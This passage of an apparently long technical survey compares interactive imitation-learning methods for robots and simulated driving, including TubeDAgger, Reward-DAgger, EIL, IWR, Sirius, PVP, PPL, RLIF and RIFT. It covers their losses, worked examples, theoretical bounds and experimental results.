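*TubeDAgger* (Lemmel, Kranzl and colleagues, 2025) replaces LazyDAgger's classifier with a *reach-tube*, a region of states that the expert is likely to pass through. A program computes the tube from the expert's runs before training starts. The tube consists of one ellipsoid per time step, which contains the states the expert can reach at that step, with a confidence of 80% in these experiments. The system measures how far the current state is from the centre of its ellipsoid, as a fraction of the radius. With thresholds of 0.8 and 0.5, for example, the expert takes over when the state is more than 80% of the way to the edge, and hands back control when it is less than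 50% of the way.

The learner may act quite differently from the expert as long as it stays inside the tube. Because this gate does not depend on agreement between networks, it can respond to a confident mistake that an ensemble would miss, but only after the mistake has moved the car some way from the expert's usual path.

TubeDAgger's main benefit in simulation was less switching. Its learners solved a pendulum task after an average of 32 switches, compared with 284 for EnsembleDAgger and 1,426 for LazyDAgger. On a four-legged robot the difference was much smaller, with 187 switches for TubeDAgger, 220 for EnsembleDAgger and 242 for LazyDAgger. The paper's appendix gives different counts for the same tasks, so the size of the reduction is uncertain. TubeDAgger's final policies were also sometimes worse. On a simulated running robot, its policy scored 9,135, compared with 10,197 for LazyDAgger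 and 10,790 for EnsembleDAgger.

The method's performance depended on its thresholds, though less than LazyDAgger's did. Lemmel and colleagues present it as not needing new thresholds for each task, but when they raised the thresholds on the running robot from 0.5 and 0.8 to 0.9 and 1, the score fell from 7,338 to below zero in one version of the method. The width of the tube also matters, because the expert is in control nearly all the time if it is too narrow, which turns training into behaviour cloning, and the learner gets too little help if it is too wide.

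To pick the right ellipsoid, the system must also know how far into a run it is. A car that has waited at a red light would be in the wrong place for its time step even if it had driven perfectly, so the method suits repetitive movements that always start the same way better than traffic.

*Reward-DAgger*, from October 2026, needs neither a tube nor a schedule. It uses a general-purpose model that looks at camera images and a written instruction, such as "stack the red block on top of the blue block", and estimates progress on a scale from 0 to 1. The model, Robometer-4B, has already trained on many robot tasks and stays fixed from then on. The gate looks for two patterns in its estimates:

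- A sharp loss of progress, as when the robot drops an object. Over the last 75 steps, the estimates fall almost steadily, and the latest is at least 0.05 below the highest.
- A lack of progress, as when the robot keeps missing its grasp. Over the last 225 steps, the estimates show no upward trend.

The system measures the trend as a rank correlation between progress and time, which is 1 if progress rises at every step and −1 if it falls at every step. The first pattern requires a correlation below −0.9, and the second a correlation below 0. If progress fell steadily from 0.60 to 0.50 over 75 steps, the system would ask for help. A steady fall from 0.60 to 0.58 would be too small to match the first pattern. Similar patterns preceded people's takeovers in Teegavarapu and colleagues' study.

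Reward-DAgger has no rule for handing back control, because the expert finishes the attempt. The policy then trains by imitation on the original demonstrations and the new corrections. A progress estimate could also serve as a reward for reinforcement learning, but a policy that maximised it might learn to exploit the model's errors. In Reward-DAgger, an error in the estimate leads to a missed or needless request but cannot produce a wrong label, because the expert supplies the labels.

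The settings carried over fairly well between tasks. When the researchers tuned them on three simulated tasks and tested them on a fourth, the gate distinguished successes from failures as accurately, on average, as a gate tuned on the fourth task itself, but it was about 7% slower to respond. Settings tuned on a single task were less reliable.

The researchers then used the simulation settings unchanged on a real robot arm, with a human expert. The table gives the policies' success rates without help, both before training and after two rounds of corrections. Diff-DAgger is a robot-gated method for diffusion policies, which build up an action by removing noise in steps. It uses the policy's error in removing noise as a measure of uncertainty.

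| Task | Before | Reward-DAgger | ThriftyDAgger | Diff-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking two blocks | 65% | 80% | 55% | 70% |
| Putting a marker in a cup | 20% | 40% | 25% | 40% |
| Moving bread from a toaster to a bowl | 35% | 45% | 50% | 30% |
| Taking two objects out of a basket | 75% | 90% | 80% | 80% |

Each rate comes from 20 attempts, so a single attempt changes it by 5 percentage points. Over all four tasks, Reward-DAgger's policies succeeded in 51 of 80 attempts, ThriftyDAgger's in 42 and Diff-DAgger's in 44, compared with 39 before training. ThriftyDAgger's and Diff-DAgger's gates often interrupted attempts that were going well, while Reward-DAgger's rarely did.

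The paper also reports a "return on human effort", which is the success rate of the policy and expert together, divided by 1 plus the share of attempts in which the expert takes over. If the pair always succeeds but the expert takes over in half the attempts, the return is 1/1.5, or about 0.67. Reward-DAgger had the highest return in most of the real-robot comparisons. In these comparisons, however, an annotator judged whether a person could still have rescued the interrupted attempts, and the expert did not finish them.

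Reward-DAgger responds only once a failure is visible. In simulation, where the robot acted 20 times per second, the second rule needed more than 11 seconds of estimates before it could trigger. That delay is acceptable for a robot that keeps missing a block, but a drifting car would leave the road long before the rule triggered.

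## Learning from the moment of takeover

HG-DAgger keeps three steps of the ten-step drive and discards seven, but the discarded steps still carry some information. The human did not intervene in steps 1 to 3, which suggests that the driving was acceptable, and took over right after steps 4 to 6, which suggests that something had gone wrong there. AIM used this kind of timing to decide when to call the expert. Several human-gated methods use it to train the policy itself, and each depends on a guess about why the person stepped in or held back.

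### Good enough until someone steps in

Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), which Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues introduced in *Learning from Interventions* (2020), starts from a simple model of the person:

1. The expert considers some combinations of state and action good enough.
2. While the learner stays among these, the expert leaves it alone, even if the expert would have acted differently.
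3. As soon as the learner leaves them, the expert takes over and steers back.

The learner therefore only has to stay in states where the expert sees no need to step in, and copy the expert's recovery when it leaves them, rather than match the expert everywhere.

EIL trains a score Q(s, a), and the policy picks the action with the lowest score. Despite the notation, this is not an estimate of future reward or cost. It only has to satisfy three constraints, in which B is a fixed threshold (0 in the experiments):

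- Q(s, a) ≤ B for the learner's steps when no takeover follows soon after;
- Q(s, a) > B for the learner's last few steps before a takeover;
- Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) during a takeover, where a is the expert's action and a′ is any other.

Training replaces each constraint with a penalty that grows with the size of the violation. The first two penalties, max(0, Q − B) and max(0, B − Q), make up the bounds loss ℓ_B. The third, max(0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)) summed over all other actions, is the classification loss ℓ_C. The combined loss is

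ℓ = ℓ_B + λℓ_C,

with λ = 1 in the experiments.

Suppose EIL treats the last three steps before a takeover as bad, which happens to be right for the ten-step drive. The learner's action at step 2 scores 0.4, which is too high for a good step, so the penalty is 0.4. Its action at step 5 scores −0.3, which is too low for a bad step, so the penalty is 0.3. At step 7 the human steers left, which scores 0.2, while driving straight scores −0.1 and steering right scores 0.5. The human's action should have the lowest score, so the penalty is 0.2 − (−0.1) = 0.3. The three penalties add up to 1.0. Because they have no margin, giving every action a score of exactly B would also reduce them all to zero, even though it would not rank the actions.

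HG-DAgger amounts to training on ℓ_C alone. In the counterexample with two forks, this allowed the learner to go left at the first fork on every run. The bounds loss penalizes going left because it leads to a takeover. Spencer and colleagues prove that at least one policy in the sequence has a combined loss close to the lowest achievable in hindsight, measured on the states that policy reaches itself. The same holds for ℓ_B alone, so even an expert who can only press an emergency stop can teach the learner to avoid situations that require a stop. As with DAgger, the proof needs a convex loss, which the linear scores in the car experiments provide.

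On the one-tenth-scale car, the policy chose among 64 short manoeuvres by scoring a few features, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. EIL learned to take a right-hand turn without collisions after 1,120 steps, 311 of them under expert control. A few hundred steps of expert control take about one minute, according to the 2020 paper. A policy trained by behaviour cloning on 1,680 demonstrated steps still had collisions.

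On the real car, EIL did not save the expert any work, since HG-DAgger needed only 223 expert steps to stop colliding. EIL drove more smoothly than HG-DAgger, with a jerkiness of 0.0135 against 0.0217, while the human's was 0.0114. In simulation, EIL needed the fewest expert steps, but the expert was a program that rated the car using the same kind of score the learner was trying to fit.

The third rule is the weak point because nobody reacts at once. EIL allows for this delay by marking a window of steps before the takeover as bad. Spencer and colleagues used 15 steps on the car because it plans 15 steps ahead, which is longer than the expert takes to react. If the window is too short, part of the drift counts as good enough and the learner is trained to repeat it. If it is too long, steps 1 to 3 of the drive count as bad. Spencer and colleagues report that a poorly chosen window gradually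 lowers performance to HG-DAgger's level. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* extends their score to takeovers that come much later.

The second rule can also fail, because people differ in what they let pass. Spencer and colleagues varied how strict a simulated expert was. A very strict expert used many labels and kept the learner from reaching varied states it could have learned from, while a very lenient one gave almost no feedback. Intermediate strictness worked best. Inconsistency did more lasting damage. In a racing game where the expert program often gave very different scores to similar-looking states, EIL and HG-DAgger learned faster than DAgger at first but then stopped improving.

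### Cloning the learner's own steps

A less ambitious way to use the discarded steps is to clone them along with the takeovers. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, argue that a policy trained only on human actions can change a lot between rounds and then make new mistakes in different states. Cloning the learner's own steps too keeps the policy close to its previous version, so it is more likely to reach the states where people have supplied corrections.

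Their method, Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR), rests on an assumption about *bottlenecks*. These are places where only a precise series of movements works, such as the last centimetre before a coffee pod drops into its slot. People are assumed to take over when the robot struggles to enter a bottleneck and to let go once it is through. Takeovers would then mark the steps that matter most, so IWR gives each human step the weight

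α = number of learner steps / number of human steps,

and each learner step a weight of 1. The ten-step drive has seven learner steps and three human ones, so α = 7/3 and the two groups count equally. In practice, each training batch takes half its samples from each group.

Mandlekar and colleagues justify the scheme by treating the person as an editor of the data. The person replaces the parts of a run that would have failed but leaves most of the policy's steps unchanged. Cloning the edited runs then amounts to improving a lower bound on the logarithm of the return. Training never uses the return, which appears only in this argument.

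In the experiments, people watched a simulated robot arm in a web browser and corrected it by moving a smartphone. One person taught it to thread a rod through a ring, and three people taught it to make coffee. The methods below the first row all received the same number of additional human actions.

| Training data | Threading | Coffee |
|---|---|---|
| 30 initial demonstrations | 58.0% | 52.0% |
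| Further demonstrations | 76.7% | 64.9% |
| Takeovers only (HG-DAgger) | 75.3% | 69.6% |
| Takeovers and learner steps, unweighted | 74.7% | not tested |
| Takeovers and learner steps, weighted (IWR) | 87.3% | 87.5% |

Keeping the learner's steps without the weighting did no better than HG-DAgger in the final round of threading. To check whether IWR's advantage came from collecting better data, Mandlekar and colleagues applied its weighting to the data from the HG-DAgger runs. The resulting policies succeeded 87.3% of the time at threading and 85.6% at coffee, so the improvement came almost entirely from how training used the data. All these figures come from the best checkpoint of each training run, which makes every method look somewhat better than it would in use.

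If people take over for reasons other than bottlenecks, IWR gives extra weight to the wrong steps. For example, if a nervous driver takes over on an empty straight, the steps on that straight get extra weight. IWR also doesn't detect mistakes, so it clones the drift in steps 4 to 6 with the same weight as the good driving before it.

Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, remove those steps. Their system, Sirius, is meant for robots already at work. An operator watches and steps in whenever necessary to get the job done, and the robot retrains on the log. Sirius sorts the log into four classes: demonstrations, takeovers, the 15 steps before each takeover, and the learner's remaining steps. Each step in class c gets the weight

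w = P*(c) / P(c),

where P(c) is the share of the class in the data and P*(c) is the share it should have in training. Sirius sets P* to one half for takeovers and zero for the steps before them. Demonstrations keep their true share, and the learner's remaining steps make up the rest.

In a log of 1,000 steps with ten takeovers of ten steps each, takeovers make up 10% of the steps, so IWR and Sirius both give each takeover step a weight of 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. The table shows how much each class contributes to training.

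| Class | Steps | HG-DAgger | IWR | Sirius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 200 | 67% | 11% | 20% |
| Takeovers | 100 | 33% | 50% | 50% |
| 15 steps before each takeover | 150 | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| Other learner steps | 550 | 0% | 31% | 30% |

IWR treats demonstrations like any other step outside a takeover, which is why their share falls to 11%.

Liu and colleagues tested Sirius on two simulated and two real assembly and packing tasks. They report success rates 8% higher than the best earlier methods in simulation and 27% higher on the real robots. In simulation, performance fell when they removed the special weight of any one class, and it peaked when takeovers made up half of the training data. When Sirius kept only 500 runs, discarding those with the fewest takeovers first, the resulting policy did at least as well as one trained on the full log. Those 500 runs were 15% of the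 log on one task and 30% on the other. The real-robot results are less certain because they come from one training run per method and each task had a single operator.

The window of 15 steps matches the roughly two seconds that the operator took to react. With a slower operator, some mistakes would fall outside the window and Sirius would clone them. With a faster one, Sirius would discard some good steps, whereas EIL would treat them as mistakes. *Human-assisted Robotic Policy Refinement via Action Preference Optimization* (2025), which works with large pretrained robot models, labels the steps before a takeover as undesirable and keeps them for training, so the length of the window matters more than it does in Sirius.

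### Scoring both actions during a takeover

While the human drives, the system can still compute what the learner would have done. *Proxy Value Propagation* (PVP), from Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, stores this overruled action, aₙ, next to the human's action, a_h. It then trains a Q-function on both with the loss

[Q(s, a_h) − 1]² + [Q(s, aₙ) + 1]²,

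which pulls the value of the human's action toward +1 and that of the overruled one toward −1. AIM uses nearly the same loss with the signs reversed, but only to decide when to ask for help. In PVP, the policy trains to choose the action with the highest Q, so these values take the place that a task reward would have in reinforcement learning.

The targets cover only the states in which the human was driving. To reach the others, PVP applies the same temporal-difference term as AIM to every recorded step, including the learner's own:

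[Q(s, a) − γ max Q(s′, a′)]².

Again, γ is 0.99 and there is no reward. Giving the learner a reward of +1 for each human action would not work, because the learner could get it by driving badly enough to cause a takeover.

In the ten-step drive, steering back at step 7 gets a target of +1 and carrying on toward the shoulder gets −1. The maximum value at step 7 is therefore +1, and the learner's drift at steps 6, 5 and 4 gets values of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97. These are the same values as in AIM, where they served as a warning, but here they mark the drift as good behavior.

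In practice, PVP does discourage the drift somewhat, mainly while the learner cannot yet recover from it. For continuous actions such as steering, PVP builds on an algorithm called TD3, which replaces the maximum with the value of the action that a slowly updated copy of the policy would take. The target for step 6 is −0.99 as long as that copy would continue toward the shoulder at step 7, and it rises to 0.99 once the copy has learned to steer back.

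This follows from the assumption that the human agrees with whatever the learner does unopposed. That assumption is false for steps 4 to 6, and PVP has no window before the takeover to correct for the human's slow reactions.

Finally, PVP keeps human and learner steps in separate buffers and draws half of every training batch from each, much as IWR does. Takeovers become rarer as the learner improves, and some skills take up very few steps. When batches were drawn evenly from all the data, the few steps in which the human showed the car how to pull away were heavily outnumbered, and the policy sometimes failed to accelerate at the start even after several demonstrations.

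Peng and colleagues tested PVP in the MetaDrive simulator with real people, who took over using a keyboard. HACO (Human-AI Copilot Optimization) is an earlier method that also learns values from takeovers.

| Method | Human steps | All steps | Success without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| PVP | 14,600 | 40,000 | 85.7% |
| IWR | 35,800 | 45,000 | 46.5% |
| HACO | 19,200 | 40,000 | 13.9% |
| PVP without the temporal-difference term | 13,500 | 40,500 | 22.0% |

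A person driving alone succeeded 97% of the time, while a policy cloned from 30,000 steps of human driving succeeded 7% of the time. The last row suggests that most of PVP's performance depends on spreading the values beyond the takeovers.

The evidence is weaker than the gaps between the methods suggest. Five students took part, and Peng and colleagues repeated the rival methods less often because human time was scarce. They report a spread wherever they repeated an experiment, and only PVP has one in this comparison, so the other results appear to be from single runs. A single run could score low because of an unlucky choice of driver as well as chance differences in the network. Each result also comes from the best checkpoint. PVP reached 81% with a steering wheel and 92% with a gamepad, so at least its own result does not depend on the keyboard.

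Results from a second simulator, CARLA, support the same conclusion. PVP succeeded 73% of the time there, IWR 60% and HACO 40%. PVP's success rate fell to 33% without either the balanced batches or the learner's own steps, and to 20% when the policy chose its actions partly at random. Participants said that the partly random policy made the car sway so much that they could not respond in time when it suddenly headed for the side of the road. The quality of the takeover signal therefore depends partly on how well the person watching can predict the learner's actions.

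Peng and colleagues also calculate what an imperfect human costs during training. Let κ be the chance per step that the learner does something unwanted and nobody steps in, ε the chance that the human's own action is unwanted, and ψ the share of steps under human control. The expected number of unwanted actions, with later ones discounted by γ, is at most

(κ + εψ) / (1 − γ).

If κ and ε are both 0.01 and the human drives 37% of the time, the bound is 1.37, and missed takeovers account for 1 of that. The bound applies only to driving during training, not to the finished policy.

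A different problem arises if people react to something other than the learner's current action, such as the stalled progress that Teegavarapu and colleagues found before takeovers. A target of −1 at the moment of takeover may then penalize a reasonable action and not the earlier mistake.

The loss also makes no exception for cases where the learner and the human agree. If the learner would have done exactly what the human did at step 9, the same action gets targets of +1 and −1, so the best fit is 0. AIM avoids this with its tolerance ε.

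### Correcting mistakes before they happen

A good supervisor steps in before the learner reaches dangerous states, so the data contain no corrections for those states. Cai, Peng and Zhou, who also developed AIM, fill this gap with predicted states in a method called PPL (*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, 2025).

Once per second, PPL predicts where the car would go if the learner repeated its current action for the next ten steps, and draws this path on the screen. The person takes over if the path leads to a crash or off the road. At each step of the takeover, the system then does the following:

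1. It records the state s, the human's action a_h and the action aₙ that the learner would have taken.
2. It predicts the next L states that the car would reach by repeating aₙ.
3. It records, for s and each of the predicted states, that the human prefers a_h to aₙ.

With L = 4, one step of human driving yields five preferences. At step 4 of the ten-step drive, the person might see that the path runs onto the shoulder and take over. PPL would then have preferences for steering back at step 4 and at four positions closer to the shoulder that the car has not visited.

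The policy trains on two losses. One is ordinary cloning of the human's actions in the states where the human drove. The other applies to every recorded preference:

−log σ(β log π(a_h | s̃) − β log π(aₙ | s̃)).

Here s̃ is the real or predicted state, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and β is 0.1. The loss is 0.75 if the policy gives the learner's action three times the probability of the human's, 0.69 if it gives both the same probability, and 0.64 if it gives the human's action three times the probability of the learner's. Similar losses are often used to train language models on human preferences.

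PPL assumes that the person stepped in because of the predicted path, and that the same correction would still be better than the learner's action at later points on that path. The second assumption becomes less plausible further along the path. For example, a slight turn of the wheel may be enough at step 4 but far too little once the car has one tyre on the shoulder.

Cai and colleagues express this trade-off in a bound on how far the learner's return can fall short of the human's. Leaving out constants, it is

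√(ε + δ_pref) + δ_dist.

Here ε is the policy's error in fitting the preferences. The term δ_dist is the mismatch between the states in the preference data and those the learner visits on its own, and δ_pref is the mismatch between the recorded pairs of actions and those the human and the learner would produce in those states. Predicting further ahead should reduce δ_dist and increase δ_pref. In MetaDrive, success peaked at L = 4 and declined with longer predictions.

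The table gives the results with real people in MetaDrive after 10,000 steps of training.

| Method | Human steps | Success without help |
|---|---|---|
| PPL | 2,900 | 76% |
| PVP | 4,900 | 46% |
| IWR | 5,200 | 23% |
| HACO | 6,300 | 11% |
| EIL | 6,900 | 1% |

PVP's score is lower than in its own paper because it had a quarter of the training steps. It still leads IWR, this time with five training runs per method, which makes the earlier comparison more credible. EIL's 1% may be a result of adapting it to MetaDrive, which requires continuous steering and acceleration, whereas Spencer and colleagues built EIL to choose from a list of manoeuvres. On a simulated table-wiping task with a trained network as the expert, EIL reached 53%, close to IWR's 51% and PVP's 58%, while PPL reached 80%.

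PPL changes both when the person steps in and how the policy learns from it, so the table cannot show which change helped. In further tests, the expert was a trained network that always took over based on the predicted path, so differences in the results came from how the policy learned. After 10,000 steps, the full method succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 42% without the preference loss and 4% without the cloning loss.

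In another version, the policy cloned the expert's action in the predicted states and succeeded 36% of the time, less than with no predicted states. The expert's correction is apparently a poor action in many of those states, even though it is better than what the learner was about to do, which is all that a preference requires.

The predictions don't have to be very accurate. Cai and colleagues first used the simulator to look ahead, which no real car can do. Replacing it with a simple model of the car's motion that treated all other traffic as stationary lowered success only from 81% to 78%. However, all the experiments were in simulation. The displayed path is also biased because it shows the learner repeating one action for a full second, so a learner that was about to turn the wheel can look as if it will leave the road. The person then takes over for a mistake that would not have happened,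 and PPL records preferences against an action that was fine for one step.

Two methods for robot arms, both from late 2026, also learn from comparisons. *PreferenceFlow* (2026) leaves the original policy unchanged and trains a separate model to score the human's action above the robot's. This model then steers the policy's actions while the robot is working. The scores reflect which of two actions people would prefer, not how much return either would bring. To keep the model from interfering with routine movements, training penalises it for pushing the policy away from actions in the original demonstrations.

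*Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) keeps querying the policy on a fixed schedule while the human is in control. It pairs each series of actions the policy proposes with a preferred series, the actions the robot actually carried out over the same steps. Unlike PPL, it needs no predicted states, but a takeover that falls between two scheduled queries yields no pairs. The preferred series may also run past the end of the takeover, in which case the method treats some of the policy's own actions as corrections.

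## Using takeovers as a reward

Suppose a safety driver sees a collision coming and slams on the brakes. HG-DAgger would train the learner to do the same in that situation, and PVP would give braking the highest score, but it would be better for the learner not to get so close in the first place. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) use this example to argue that people often detect a mistake more easily than they correct it. Their method, RLIF (Reinforcement Learning via Intervention Feedback), therefore turns the timing of takeovers into a reward instead of imitating the driver's actions.

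### One round of RLIF

Each round has five steps:

1. The learner drives while the expert watches.
2. The expert takes over when the learner does badly, and either drives for a few steps or hands control straight back.
3. The system gives a reward of −1 to the learner's last step before each takeover, and 0 to every other step, including the expert's.
4. It adds all the steps to the data from earlier rounds.
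5. It trains the policy on the whole data set by reinforcement learning.

Because the data include actions by the expert and by earlier policies, the last step needs an *off-policy* algorithm, one that can learn from actions the current policy did not choose. Luo and colleagues used an existing algorithm, RLPD, unchanged. The data set can also start with demonstrations, whose steps all get a reward of 0.

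In the ten-step drive, only step 6 gets a reward of −1. The human's steering at steps 7 to 9 gets 0, the same as the learner's good driving at steps 1 to 3, and nothing in the data marks the human's actions as correct.

Training then spreads the penalty back to earlier steps. With a discount γ of 0.99, the Q-values of the learner's actions at steps 6, 5 and 4 are at first −1, −0.99 and −0.98, whereas PVP could give the same drift positive values. The good driving at steps 3, 2 and 1 gets −0.97, −0.96 and −0.95, barely better than the drift. In later runs, if the learner holds its lane at step 4 and no takeover follows, that action gets a value of 0. Once the policy prefers holding the lane, the values of steps 1 to 3 also rise toward 0.

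Likewise, the learner receives no penalty for drifting if it can steer back before the human reacts. The reward depends only on takeovers, so it does not distinguish good driving from mediocre driving that the human lets pass.

Luo and colleagues first tested the idea on a six-by-six grid, where they could calculate values exactly. After 20 rounds of five runs each, the policy followed the best route between opposite corners, although they had trained it without the reward that defined this route.

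### What the theorem compares

The theory distinguishes the expert's policy, which is how the expert acts, from the *reference policy*, which is the standard by which the expert judges the learner. A clumsy operator, for example, may have a high standard. The theorem assumes that the expert usually takes over when the learner's action falls short of the reference policy by more than a tolerance δ, and usually doesn't otherwise.

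Let V be the expected discounted return of a policy under the true task reward, which lies between 0 and 1 per step and which the learner never sees. V* is the highest return any policy can achieve. For a policy that maximises the takeover reward, Luo and colleagues prove that

V* − V(RLIF) ≤ min{V* − V(reference), V* − V(expert)} + δε/(1 − γ).

Here ε is the rate at which the learned policy's actions differ from the expert's or from the reference policy's, whichever is larger, in the states the learned policy visits. Their corresponding bound for DAgger is

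V* − V(DAgger) ≤ V* − V(expert) + δε/(1 − γ),

where ε counts only disagreements with the expert.

With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.5 and ε = 0.2, the last term in both bounds is 0.5 × 0.2 / 0.01 = 10. If the best policy has a return of 90, the reference policy 85 and the expert 70, RLIF's policy falls short of the best by at most 5 + 10 = 15, and DAgger's by at most 20 + 10 = 30.

Luo and colleagues conclude that RLIF is at least as good as DAgger under their assumptions, but the comparison is less informative than it sounds. RLIF's bound is lower in the example because its takeovers carry information about a better policy than the expert's, while the DAgger bound is derived on the assumption that the expert has no standard beyond their own actions. The "DAgger" policy in the proof also maximises a takeover reward, so the result does not describe a policy trained by imitation. Finally, RLIF's ε is the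 larger of two rates, so it can exceed DAgger's, and RLIF's bound may then be higher.

The theorem also guarantees little when the expert is very poor. It assumes that the expert's own behavior would not trigger a takeover, and its proof puts the learned policy's return within δε/(1 − γ) of both the expert's and the reference policy's. The expert's return can therefore be at most 2δε/(1 − γ) below the reference policy's, which is 20 in the example. A much worse expert fits the assumptions only if δ or ε is large, which makes the bound loose.

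### Experiments with poor experts

The experiments go much further than the theorem. Luo and colleagues trained programs of different quality to act as experts on three simulated tasks: turning a pen in a robot hand, walking on two legs (Walker2d) and hopping on one (Hopper). For RLIF, a value function trained for the task determined when the expert took over. The pen scores are success rates in percent. For the other two tasks, 100 is the score of a reference expert, so a "110% expert" scores slightly higher.

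| Task and expert | RLIF | RLIF, random takeovers | HG-DAgger | HG-DAgger, random takeovers | DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen, 90% | 88 | 43 | 73 | 74 | 78 |
| Pen, 40% | 81 | 34 | 60 | 29 | 36 |
| Pen, 10% | 64 | 28 | 29 | 9 | 9 |
| Walker2d, 110% | 109.0 | 106.5 | 53.6 | 112.7 | 57.9 |
| Walker2d, 70% | 100 | 76 | 45 | 70 | 20 |
| Walker2d, 20% | 103 | 19 | 12 | 20 | 12 |
| Hopper, 110% | 109 | 94 | 80 | 87 | 71 |
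| Hopper, 40% | 108 | 104 | 41 | 43 | 39 |
| Hopper, 15% | 108 | 75 | 25 | 24 | 20 |

With a good expert, imitation can do as well as RLIF. On Walker2d with the 110% expert, HG-DAgger with random takeovers scored slightly higher than RLIF, though the difference is within the spread between runs. As the expert gets worse, the imitation methods decline, while RLIF's performance drops somewhat on the pen task and hardly at all on the other two.

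RLIF owes much of this to the timing of the takeovers. On Walker2d with the 20% expert, its score fell from 103 to 19 when takeovers came at random. A further test varied the quality of the value function that timed the takeovers. With the 20% expert, RLIF scored 103 with the best value function, 67 with a mediocre one and 34 with a poor one. Even with the 110% expert, the poor value function lowered the score to 79, below the 103 that RLIF reached with the 20% expert and the best value function.

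However, the table does not isolate the effect of the training method, because the takeovers also differed. Takeovers for RLIF depended on the value of the learner's action, while takeovers for HG-DAgger and DAgger depended on how far the action was from the expert's. The columns with random takeovers give a fairer comparison. In those columns, RLIF leads clearly on Hopper, but the results on the other two tasks are mixed.

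All the methods also started with good demonstrations, 50 runs each for the pen and Hopper tasks and ten for Walker2d. Behaviour cloning scored 54 on the pen task, 44 on Walker2d and 65 on Hopper. With the weakest experts, HG-DAgger and DAgger fell far below these scores, apparently because bad corrections spoiled what they had learned from the demonstrations. RLIF kept the demonstrations in its data with a reward of 0 and did not have to copy the corrections, so its result with a 20% expert does not show that it could learn to walk from such an expert alone. The demonstrations may also explain why random takeovers sometimes worked, because penalising only the learner's own steps would make the demonstrated behaviour look better by comparison.

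Luo and colleagues also tested RLIF with a person supervising a real robot arm. The arm used camera images to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres. The operator took over by touching a 3D mouse and returned control by letting go. Starting from five imperfect demonstrations, the policy reached a 100% success rate after six rounds, which took about 20 minutes including resets and computation. On a second task, which was to unfold a cloth, the success rate reached 95% after seven rounds. Each rate comes from 20 trials.

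### Rewarding the human's actions

A simpler idea is to reward the actions the human takes. Peng and colleagues tried this before they settled on PVP, giving +1 to every step under human control. They report that the policy learned nothing useful, however much the human helped. It collected the reward by constantly misbehaving, so that the human had to stay in control.

Their obvious remedy, giving −1 to the action the human overruled, would have been hard to apply because reinforcement learning values an action partly by the state it leads to. The overruled action was never carried out, so nobody knows where it would have led, and trying it out on a road could cause an accident.

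RLIF avoids both problems. It penalises the last action the learner carried out, so the next state is in the log, and it gives no bonus for human control. The highest possible return is 0, which the learner gets by never causing a takeover. Each takeover lowers the return by 1 before discounting. A smaller problem remains because discounting reduces the penalty for a takeover 100 steps away to 0.37, so a learner that cannot avoid a takeover can still gain by postponing it.

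An experiment with AIM, the robot-gated method, also compares reward labels with direct labels on the Q-function. Cai and colleagues replaced AIM's usual targets with a reward of +1 for the human's action and −1 for the learner's action at each intervention. Success in the MetaDrive driving simulator fell from 82% to 61%. These labels trained the gate that triggers requests for help, while the policy still learned by imitation, so the result suggests that rewards are a worse way to train AIM's gate but does not test RLIF.

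A bonus for human actions can work if training keeps it from spreading backward. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu and colleagues add such a bonus, b, to a task reward r that marks success. They train two Q-functions with these targets:

- task: r + γ Q_task(s′, a′)
- optimistic: r + b + γ Q_task(s′, a′), with b only on steps where the human acts

The policy follows the optimistic Q-function, with a small behavior-cloning loss on the human's actions. In the ten-step drive, suppose the bonus b is 0.5 and the car has not yet reached its destination, so r is 0. With a single Q-function, the human's correction at step 7 would have a value of at least 0.5. Once the learner had copied that correction, the drift at step 6 would have a value of at least 0.99 × 0.5, or about 0.5, because it led to the correction. With two Q-functions, the target for step 6 uses only the task values of step 7, so the bonus never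 raises the value of the drift.

In simulation, Q-OIL's success rate stayed stable as the bonus b increased from 0.01 to 0.5. Without the second Q-function, the success rate fell as b increased. However, Q-OIL needs a signal of task success, which RLIF was designed to work without.

### Avoiding takeovers without doing the task

RLIF penalizes the learner for takeovers but does not reward it for completing the task. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) demonstrates the problem with a simulated lunar lander. A programmed supervisor steps in when the craft descends too fast near the ground. A policy trained with RLIF learned to avoid takeovers by staying away from the ground, so it never landed.

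Pronovost and colleagues consider the set of all policies that cause no takeovers. If the supervisor objects to every action that differs from the best one, this set contains only the best behaviour, and avoiding takeovers solves the task. If the supervisor objects to just one bad action in one state, the set contains a huge number of policies, most of them useless. They measure how informative the takeovers are by the largest difference in true return between any two policies in the set. A small difference means any policy without takeovers will do.

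Within this set, every policy has a takeover return of 0. RLIF's algorithm also gives a small bonus for varied actions, so it tends toward the most random behaviour the supervisor tolerates.

Pronovost and colleagues propose choosing the policy closest to the one that training started from, which might be a clone of some demonstrations. Their method, RIFT (Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning), maximises the discounted sum over all steps of

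−φ(s, a) − ωD(s),

where φ is the probability of a takeover, D measures how far the policy's action probabilities have moved from the starting policy's (the KL divergence), and ω is a small weight, 0.001 for the lander. The lander trained with RIFT did land. Like RLIF, RIFT needs no task reward, but it relies on the starting policy to convey what the task is. When the starting policy had itself learned only from takeover penalties, it succeeded nearly half the time, and RIFT did not improve it. Pronovost and colleagues also prove that no rule for choosing among policies without takeovers is right for every possible task.

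They then delayed the takeovers by a fixed number of steps, as a slow human might. The table shows how often the lander succeeded.

| Delay in steps | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 99% |
| 8 | 27% | 100% |
| 16 | 39% | 99% |
| 32 | 1% | 99% |

RIFT also withstood missed takeovers. When the supervisor ignored 99% of the steps that needed a takeover, RIFT still succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 20% for RLIF. Needless takeovers harmed RIFT more, because each one ended the run and the rest of it was never observed. When 99% of otherwise good runs ended this way, RIFT's success rate fell to 61%, about the same as RLIF's 59%.

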